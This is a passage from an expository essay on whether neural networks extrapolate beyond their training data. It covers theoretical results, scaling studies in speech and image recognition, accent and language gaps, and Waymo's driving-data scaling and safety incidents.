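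The networks did extrapolate straight-line functions when the examples covered every direction from the origin. If one input was constant or always positive during training, they often got these functions wrong. The photographs had a similar gap because they included no cows on beaches, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such gaps are one reason accidental associations hurt extrapolation.

A network built from tanh or sigmoid functions levels off for large inputs because those functions do. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast outside its training interval. A network whose output becomes a straight line or a constant can't follow a wave for long. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that ReLU,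 tanh and sigmoid networks all fail to extrapolate simple periodic functions. They propose replacing those functions with x + sin²(x), which rises in a repeating pattern.

Dakhmouche and Gorji instead combine subnetworks of different depths, on the theory that more varied building blocks can produce more kinds of behaviour. This reduced the error on a sine wave outside the training interval from 1.172 to 0.082. On a tanh curve, which ordinary networks already handled, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the improvement was about 23 percent at the shortest forecasting distance and about 1 percent at the longest. The method seems to replace one bias with another more than it improves extrapolation in general.

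Networks trained on images and text show a different pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of objects. As the inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards a single constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10 percent for each. They trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals than familiar ones, so the parameters that layers add regardless of the input dominate the answer. Inputs deliberately altered to fool the network were among the exceptions.

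This counts against Anandkumar's claim that models are usually overconfident outside their data. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far enough from their training examples. The two results concern different kinds of input outside the data. A sketch of a dog still has pixel values in the normal range, and its signal weakens inside the network. The 2018 result is about inputs that move ever further away, where the straight pieces of the network's function keep rising until one class dominates.

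On unfamiliar inputs, a network tends to fall back on a constant guess, which is an average learned from its training data. Developers can use this guess to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, abstaining is the best choice when the network cannot identify the input, so the networks tended to abstain on unfamiliar images. Caution does not make the predictions correct, however, and more data of the same kind only improves the estimate of the average.

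### Why the data cannot choose

A better training method would not remove the difficulty, because the examples do not determine the correct values outside their range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sine function and the polynomial made of the first five terms of its power series. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

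A network trained on the sine between −π and π and tested from π to 3π had an error of 0.3 percent inside the training range and 155.9 percent outside it. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3 percent in both ranges. These two inputs place x on a circle, where the test range covers the same points as the training range, so the network only has to interpolate. This works only if the process repeats. Measured against the polynomial, which does not repeat, the second network's predictions were wrong by 99.8 percent.

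Pretraining can supply the same kind of bias. Aguilar and colleagues also tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many other time series. Its error on the sine was 8.9 percent with no hint about periodicity, far below that of the network trained from scratch. But it also continued the polynomial data as a wave, with an error of 99.8 percent. Pretraining had taught it which continuations are common, which helps only when the new series continues in one of those ways.

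In physics, this choice matters for kinetic energy. For an object of mass m and speed v, Newton's formula is ½mv² and the relativistic one is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. At 1 percent of light speed, about 3,000 kilometres per second, the two differ by 0.0075 percent. At 90 percent, the relativistic energy is about 3.2 times the Newtonian. Training data from objects slower than 1 percent of light speed provide almost no basis for choosing between the formulas, and a network trained on them may well learn neither.

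Enough data inside the training range can in principle detect even a tiny difference between two laws, but a few measurements slightly further out can distinguish them just as well. Aguilar and colleagues derive how reliably any test can tell two candidate laws apart, given the gap between them, the noise and the number of measurements. If each measurement of energy has a random error of 1 percent, their formula gives about 270,000 measurements to pick the right law 97.5 percent of the time at 1 percent of light speed. At 10 percent of light speed, where the laws differ by 0.76 percent, 27 measurements are enough.

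That calculation still assumes that only two laws are possible. A third law could match Newton's exactly up to 1 percent of light speed and depart smoothly from it at higher speeds, and no measurement inside the range could distinguish it from Newton's. Physicists would reject such a law because nothing else they know suggests a change at that speed, but that reason comes from outside the dataset.

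### Assumptions that make extrapolation provable

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) groups the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three kinds. A researcher can assume a formula with a few unknown constants, such as a straight line; a general property, such as that the function always rises or that it repeats; or a mechanism, such as a physical law.

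Their own proposal assumes a general property, that the function behaves no more extremely beyond the data than within them. In the simplest version, its slope outside the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. If the seller's sales rise by between 4 and 6 cones per degree throughout the records, and reach 225 at 90 degrees, sales at 110 must lie between 305 and 345. The method gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range widens with distance from the data. The range will be wrong if sales fall above 105 degrees because people stay indoors.

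For y = x² on −1 to 1, the slope runs from −2 to 2. The assumption then confines the value at 3 to between −3 and 5, but the true value is 9. Pfister and Bühlmann also allow the assumption to apply to higher derivatives. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the second-order version puts both limits at 1 + 2 × 2 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 9, which is correct. The data are the same in both cases, so the change of assumption alone corrects the error. Noise makes the higher-order version harder to use, because small errors in the data produce large errors in estimated second derivatives.

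More data can help outside the training range if a researcher assumes that the function belongs to a limited family. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, use the fact that if the true function and the model are both polynomials of limited degree, the difference between them is one too. Such a difference can't be tiny throughout the training range and arbitrarily large a fixed distance outside it, so the error outside is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error inside. The distance affects the size of this multiple but adds no separate error that data can't remove.

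Suppose a model is trained on examples spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true function belongs to the family of functions it can fit. Its error at 3 can then be up to about 5 times its typical error inside the range for straight lines, 30 times for polynomials of degree 2, 169 times for degree 3 and 38 million times for degree 10. For example, if a degree-2 polynomial fitted to x² has a typical error of 0.001 inside the range, its error at 3 is at most about 0.03. A more flexible family is more likely to contain the true function, but it can also amplify small errors far more outside the range.

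Wei and colleagues tested extrapolation on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point, as a magnet does when it loses its magnetism on heating. They trained models on one side of the change and tested them on the other. Magnetisation appears suddenly, but researchers compute it from an energy surface that varies smoothly, so a model can predict across the change by extending that surface. Polynomials had average errors of 2 to 12 percent of the typical variation in the unseen phase, while ordinary networks had errors of 23 to 40 percent on four of the systems.

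On the fifth system, a layer of fluid heated from below, the network had the lowest error. The temperature profile in the unseen phase does not depend on the strength of the heating, and a tanh network's output levels off, so its prediction there happened to be nearly right. The network still located the critical point less accurately than the other methods. The polynomial family contained the true function exactly in only one of the five systems, yet the predicted limits on the error held in all of them. The measured error multiple mostly grew as a power of the distance between the training data and the critical point.

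Adcock and colleagues extend the multiplying argument to functions of many variables. They consider holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series reproduces them around every point. Two such functions that agree on an interval must also agree outside it, so data inside a range determine the function outside it, although small errors may grow quickly with distance. They prove that the error on a wider range can fall at the same rate as the error inside if the function is holomorphic and each variable matters less than the one before. The smoothness condition becomes much stricter as the range widens. For an error that shrinks roughly like 1/n, doubling the range of every variable requires a condition about 18 times stricter than widening it by 10 percent does.

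Their proof for networks concerns a specially constructed family that imitates polynomials, so it does not guarantee the same result for every network. But they also trained standard networks, one on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another on the equations of fluid flow. In both, the error on the shifted test cases kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than the ordinary error. Many equations in physics have holomorphic solutions, so this exception covers much of science. It does not cover behavior that changes abruptly outside the training range, such as a crowd going home when the heat becomes unbearable.

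Shen and Meinshausen found another way to extrapolate, which assumes that random variation affects a function's input. Statisticians usually assume that it affects the output, as when sales at a given temperature scatter around an average. Suppose the seller's thermometer reads 88 degrees, but the temperature in the queue is sometimes 84 and sometimes 92. The sales on those 88-degree days then contain information about sales at 92, which lies outside the recorded range. A model that fits the average loses this information, but one that fits the whole spread of outcomes can recover it. Shen and Meinshausen prove that the data determine the function everywhere if the function always rises and the noise has no upper limit.

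One test of the method used hydrocarbon readings to predict nitrogen oxides in air pollution, training on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings and testing on the rest. Beyond the training range, the predictions of ordinary networks scattered in all directions, while those of the new method stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately. When the noise is limited in size, the information also runs out beyond some distance. The readings had in effect sampled the region just outside the recorded range, so part of the apparent extrapolation was interpolation in an unrecorded variable.

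## What did scaling data do for speech and image recognition?

Developers of speech and image recognition systems have been able to keep adding data, and speech collections have grown from thousands of hours to millions. If extra data helps mainly by filling gaps between existing examples, error should fall steadily on inputs like those already collected, and much less on accents, languages and kinds of picture that the collections lack. That is roughly what happened, although the boundary between the two kinds of input is less sharp than the theory implies.

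Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a transcript has many extra words. For languages such as Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead.

### From thousands of hours of speech to millions

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 11,940 hours of transcribed English speech, each subset about twice the size of the one before. The character error rate fell in proportion to n^(−0.299), where n is the amount of data, so halving it took about ten times as much speech. The exponent was the same for two quite different network designs. On ImageNet's photographs, the share of wrong answers fell in proportion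 to n^(−0.309), so halving it took about nine times as many pictures.

These power laws held only over a certain range. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. Small networks also ran out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, a follow-up from 2019, extended such curves to estimate how much data a set of target accuracies would require. It estimated that speech recognition would need 33 times more data, and that models that predict text one character at a time would need 971 times more.

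Since the subsets were random samples of one collection, these curves measure only interpolation, which proved to be an important limit in speech recognition. LibriSpeech, a standard test, consists of recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud. In 2015 a system reached 5.3 percent error on its clean recordings, slightly better than the 5.8 percent its developers reported for people. The best error rate fell to 1.4 percent over the next seven years. But Radford, Kim and colleagues found in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) that models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings.

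Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to fix this by training on more varied audio. They collected about 680,000 hours of already transcribed audio from the internet and used it to train a system called Whisper. To measure the effect of quantity, they also trained medium-sized versions on random fractions of the collection. They tested English speech recognition on 12 datasets that were not used in training.

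| Hours of training audio, all languages | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first fourfold increase in training audio halved the English error rate, but the last increase, which was more than twelvefold, lowered it by only one percentage point. One explanation is that the error rate was already close to the lowest achievable. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper. But Radford and colleagues could not rule out that their models were too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit fully from the extra audio.

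Broader training data brought a larger gain. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model trained for LibriSpeech. Both got 2.7 percent of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. The LibriSpeech model got 28.3 percent wrong on telephone conversations and 35.6 percent on interviews with speakers of African American English, while Whisper got 13.8 and 16.2 percent wrong. Across all the datasets other than LibriSpeech, Whisper made 55 percent fewer errors on average.

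Whisper's training audio came from many speakers, rooms and microphones on the web, and much of it probably resembled the test recordings, so its results may not show extrapolation even though it had not trained on any of the test datasets. Comparisons between models and people also depend on what each has practised on. Radford and colleagues point out that a human transcriber gets little or no practice on a particular test collection, while a model has usually trained on a large sample of it, so equal scores do not show equal ability.

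Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) later separated the effects of quantity and variety in *OWLS*. They trained a billion-parameter network on between 11,250 and 180,000 hours of recordings from one mixture of sources. For Korean, Polish and Dutch, the error stopped falling beyond about 22,000 hours. When they added another 180,000 hours from a different source, the error in those languages fell sharply. The network was the same size throughout, so a lack of capacity can't explain the plateau.

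The best systems are now very accurate on ordinary speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that leading systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent in 2005, and now have rates of about 2 percent for read speech and 5 to 12 percent for spontaneous speech. On the public ranking in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the lowest average error rate for short English recordings in March 2026 was 5.42 percent, compared with 7.44 percent for a later version of Whisper.

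The Chinese company iFlytek trained its Spark-Audio model on 13 million hours of audio, about 19 times as much as Whisper had. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives an error of 1.08 percent on clean LibriSpeech. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, a model of similar size, had about ten times more audio than Spark-Audio and an error of 1.30 percent. The two models differ in design as well as data, but on this kind of speech another tenfold increase in audio evidently no longer reduces errors much.

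### Accents, rare languages and impaired speech

Errors remain much higher for speakers who are poorly represented in the training data. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested the speech systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black Americans and 19 percent for white Americans, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts. Many developers expected larger models and datasets to close such gaps.

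In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of English recordings, they compared the error rate for a standard American or British accent with the rate for the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with each of the most recent releases. One system's error rate on English from speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher than that of the system released before it.

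Different companies built these systems from different data, so the comparison is not a controlled test of scale. Picking the worst-recognized accent in each set also makes the gaps look larger than they are for most speakers. Still, the results fit the view that extra languages and hours of audio don't necessarily include more speakers with a given accent.

The same thing happens with dialects. On a test of Mandarin and its regional varieties, iFlytek found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 23.67 percent of characters wrong, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got 3.46 percent wrong. Their error rates on read sentences in standard Mandarin were close, at 3.60 and 2.90 percent. The most likely reason for the larger gap on the first test is that Alibaba had far more recordings of regional speech.

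Across languages the differences are larger still. iFlytek tested several models on read sentences in 98 languages, which it split into three groups.

| Model | 14 major languages | 20 further languages | 64 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-Audio 1.0 | 2.81% | 6.30% | 31.89% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 3.47% | 6.65% | 28.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.36% | 8.38% | 20.09% |

Openly released models do worse on many African languages. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 of them on 39 African languages. The best models got about a third of the words wrong, while the typical error rate was close to 100 percent, partly because 19 of the models had trained only on English. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), even the strongest systems got roughly a quarter to a half of the words wrong in conversations that mix an African language with English.

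Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the quantity of data. Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training audio in a language predicted Whisper's error in that language well. Error halved for every sixteenfold increase in audio, and the logarithm of the amount accounted for 83 percent of the variation. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that it accounted for only about 50 percent, and concluded that no single data law fits all languages. Spelling also matters, since Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often needed less data than English or French.

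Muchai and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar scripts can matter more than the amount of data. Arabic had the highest character error in their test, even though it has more recordings than most of the other languages. But Spark-Audio averages under 3 percent error across 14 languages, including Arabic. The high error in the first test therefore seems to come largely from what the tested models had trained on, though the two tests also used different recordings.

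Impaired speech is an even clearer case of thin coverage. Dysarthria is a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, often due to cerebral palsy or a neurological disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on eight speakers with the condition. For mild cases, the leading systems had error rates of around 1 to 2 percent, about as low as for typical speech. For severe cases, every system got more than half the words wrong. Four of the eight were large language models that accept audio, and they did no better than the others on severe cases, although they might be expected to guess unclear words from context.

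Recordings of the right kind do help. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) continued training a public recogniser on impaired speech and averaged several of the resulting models, which gave a character error rate of 7.81 percent on one test, against 15.26 percent for the official baseline. People had to record such speakers deliberately, because ordinary web audio contains few of them.

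### Photographs, drawings and rare objects

Image recognition had a problem similar to the one with LibriSpeech. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The new photographs showed the same 1,000 categories and came from the same kind of source, so slight differences in how people selected pictures were enough to raise the error noticeably.

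CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, seemed to avoid this fragility. It learned to match 400 million pictures from the web to their captions. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that matches best. In OpenAI's tests, CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet both classified 76 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored 60 percent and the standard network 25. Further training on ImageNet undid part of this benefit. Radford and colleagues report that it raised CLIP's accuracy there by 9.2 percentage points but did not improve its average on seven other collections of photographs of the same objects.

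CLIP had either learned something general about what objects look like or seen a great many sketches. An earlier study tried to determine which by training CLIP without the web images most similar to the test images, and CLIP still did well. But removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 11 million "renditions", their term for drawings, paintings and similar pictures, had remained.

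They therefore removed that whole kind of image. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort a collection of about 200 million. They kept only images that the classifiers could sort with 98 percent precision, leaving 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images each.

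| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on photographs was about 40 percent as accurate on renditions as a model trained on the same number of random web images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. These models are smaller and less accurate than OpenAI's, so the result may not carry over exactly to the largest systems, though nothing in the trend suggests that the gap would disappear.

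Much of what looked like extrapolation was therefore interpolation within a training set that nobody had inspected closely. Whisper's performance on unfamiliar datasets may have a similar explanation, but outside researchers cannot check because OpenAI has not released the training audio.

Even inside the training distribution, coverage is very uneven. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly objects such as a goldfish or a hat. They counted how often each concept appeared in both an image and its caption in five web collections of 3 million to 400 million images, then compared those counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators.

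Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training pictures of a concept, so each equal improvement required multiplying the data by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points require 10,000. The pattern held even without the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, though accuracy fell, and it also held for models trained entirely on artificial images.

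More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and largely the same ones were rare in every collection. Counts in different collections had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97. This limits what a bigger crawl of the web can achieve. If a crawl twice the size has twice as many pictures of both cats and wormsnakes, accuracy on each rises by the same number of points under the logarithmic rule, so the gap stays the same until accuracy on cats reaches its ceiling.

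Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, since many of the concepts are species that look much like others. Among the larger models, each one-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so greater capacity seems to help when examples are scarce.

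### Transfer to new kinds of input

Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of input that were missing or nearly missing from the training data. The model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on photographs still identified 17.8 percent of renditions, whereas guessing among hundreds of categories would give less than 1 percent. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, which suggests that the two kinds of picture share useful features. A few renditions still helped much more than many extra photographs.

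Speech shows the same partial transfer. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, tested models on Uneme, an endangered language that was absent from their pretraining data. The models got nearly every word and 46 percent of the characters wrong. A word counts as wrong if any sound in it is wrong. The error was only 27 percent when they scored the separate features of each sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. People everywhere make speech sounds with the same mouth and throat, so a model can recognise many of the sounds in a language before it can recognise any of the words.

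Larger models also get more out of small amounts of data. For the 50 languages with the least audio, each under 35 hours, Chen, Tian and colleagues reduced the average word error from 59 to 45 percent by enlarging the network from one billion to nine billion parameters. The data for those languages stayed the same, so the larger network probably made better use of patterns from other languages. Enlarging the network did not help when there was almost no data. Translation from Japanese, for which they had only one hour of speech with English translations, scarcely improved at any size.

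### What made these tasks suit scale

The most obvious advantage is that people produce the training data anyway. They had already put Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio online with transcripts, and they post captioned pictures too. The recordings also come largely from the population the systems will serve, at least for speakers of major languages, so a new user's voice is likely to be similar to some of the examples. The test and the method are the same for Uneme as for English, but Uneme has fewer recordings.

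The rule linking input to label also stays the same over time. A recording of someone saying "seven" will still be a recording of "seven" in ten years, so developers can pool material from different decades, unlike the ice-cream seller whose old records stopped applying when a rival opened. Transcription conventions vary a little, with some transcribers writing "7" and others "seven", and some collections separating contractions with a space. Radford and colleagues had to standardise the text before scoring Whisper, and on several datasets that alone cut the measured error by up to half.

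People can also check the answers quickly and easily. Whisper's collection appeared to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Inspection showed that most of it was English speech with English captions, and that a program had mislabeled the speech as Welsh. Any English speaker could have spotted the error by listening. The annotators who sorted photographs from renditions could review 25 pictures at a time. By contrast, checking a prediction about an untested material usually requires making the material.

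Finally, most uses of recognition tolerate some mistakes. A reader can follow a transcript in which one word in twenty is wrong, and can often see which one. How much error is acceptable depends on the use and the kind of mistake. Driving software, which also has to recognise objects, has much less room for error. Alsayegh and Masood note that replacing "medicine" or "celebration" with "medication" counts as one wrong word in either case, though only the second replacement changes the meaning. People with severe dysarthria often have limited movement as well, so some rely on their voices to control devices at home. They have the most to lose from a misheard command, and current systems make the most errors on their speech.

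## Is more driving data enough for self-driving cars?

Much of driving is recognition, since a self-driving car has to identify vehicles, people, signs and lanes from its sensors. People produce examples of driving every day, just as they produce speech and captioned pictures. The car also has to predict what other road users will do and choose a path. Recordings of human drivers show what happened next and how the driver responded, so they supply examples of both. This is why Kutz and colleagues could list autonomy with speech and vision as a field built on interpolation.

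Driving leaves much less room for error than transcription, though. Once a car can handle ordinary traffic, the remaining danger comes largely from situations that are individually rare. A large fleet encounters many of them because it drives so many miles.

### How rare situations escape the data

Suppose a situation arises on average once in m miles. The chance that a given mile does not contain it is 1 − 1/m, so the chance that none of N miles contains it is (1 − 1/m)^N, which is very close to e^(−N/m). For a situation that arises once in 50 million miles, the chance that 100 million miles of data contain no examples is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. Data of that size contain two examples on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 20,000.

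A 13.5 percent chance of missing any one situation would be tolerable if there were only a few such situations. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if there are many, assuming ten times as many kinds of situation for each tenfold increase in rarity.

| Each kind arises once in | Number of kinds | Kinds missing from 100 million miles | Kinds missing from 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
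| 5 million miles | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 million miles | 1,000 | 135 | 0 |
| 500 million miles | 10,000 | 8,200 | 1,350 |
| 5 billion miles | 100,000 | 98,000 | 82,000 |

A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet 160 of these situations in that time. With 100 million miles of data, about 77 of them would be of a kind missing from the data. With a billion miles, about 38 would be, so ten times the data only halves the number of unfamiliar situations. That number would fall faster if very rare situations were less numerous than assumed here, but nobody knows how numerous they are.

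NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reasoned similarly from mileage in October 2025, after a driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how much driving improves with larger networks and more data. They cut 447,000 hours of recorded human driving, covering 5.6 million miles, into 541 million overlapping training examples. In each one, a network received five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

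They trained 84 networks with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. The error of the best network at each level of training computation, C, followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as computation grows and the error approaches a floor, L∞. A power law without the floor fitted much worse. Part of the floor may be real unpredictability in how people drive. Baniodeh and colleagues put more weight on the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene that the networks received.

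Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that the best use of ten times the computation is to train a network with about 4.3 times as many parameters on 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

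They then let the networks steer a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and networks trained to imitate people controlled the rest. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures again fell towards a floor as training computation grew. Earlier researchers had often found that better prediction did not produce better driving, so this result is evidence in favour of scale. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law.

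The result provides little evidence of how the car handles rare situations. By the formula above, a situation that arises once in 50 million miles has an 89 percent chance of not appearing in 5.6 million miles, unless the researchers' filtering for interesting scenes happened to favour it. The simulated tests also compared the car with a recorded human drive, so they could only cover situations that somebody had recorded.

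### Crash rates

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the overall reduction as 82 percent, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, or about three compared with the 50 the company expected from human drivers.

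The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers, but both comparisons favour the cars by a wide margin.

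These crash rates are averages dominated by common situations. In 270 million miles, a fleet meets a situation that arises once in 50 million miles only about five times, so it could mishandle it every time without much effect on the crash rate. Evidence about unusual conditions has to come from individual incidents.

### Failures in unusual conditions

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the school bus cases to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and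 no collisions.

This failure came from a conflict between two features that each made sense on their own. School buses are common, so a shortage of examples does not explain it, and more miles of ordinary driving would not have corrected it.

The incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin that January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new investigation in November 2026 because most of the known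 incidents came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Stationary taxis added to the traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote workers handle each car separately. Although each dark light was a familiar case,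 having thousands at once was unfamiliar. Waymo responded by sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross with fewer requests.

Driving into closed freeway lanes has been harder to fix. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Between 1 October and 9 November, the company counted 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none with a collision or injury. In another incident, a car used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the recalls that followed, which covered all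 4,488 cars. Waymo had already corrected a fault that let cars move off while police were signalling them to stop, but its remedy for closed lanes is, for now, to keep the cars off freeways.

Baniodeh and colleagues list construction zones, road closures, emergency vehicles and freeways among the situations in their recordings. The cars on the road may use different data, but the closed lanes, like the cows on the beach, may combine familiar parts in a way the data didn't cover.

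### Making rare cases common

Developers can search their recordings for unusual scenes and give them more weight in training. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which a larger share of rare scenarios brought significant gains. Developers can also train on the driving of the road users around their cars. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on this data, every ten miles were as useful as two to three miles recorded from the car's own driver. All the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

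Simulation goes further, because a developer can replay one recorded closure thousands of times while changing the cones, the traffic or the car's speed. Some developers also generate scenes with networks trained on driving video. Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one on 4,700 hours of video, according to Baniodeh and colleagues, and larger versions produced better video. At the average speed in Waymo's recordings, 4,700 hours is less than 60,000 miles. A network trained on so little driving can place familiar objects in new arrangements, but its training data almost certainly doesn't show how people behave in a situation that arises once in 50 million miles.

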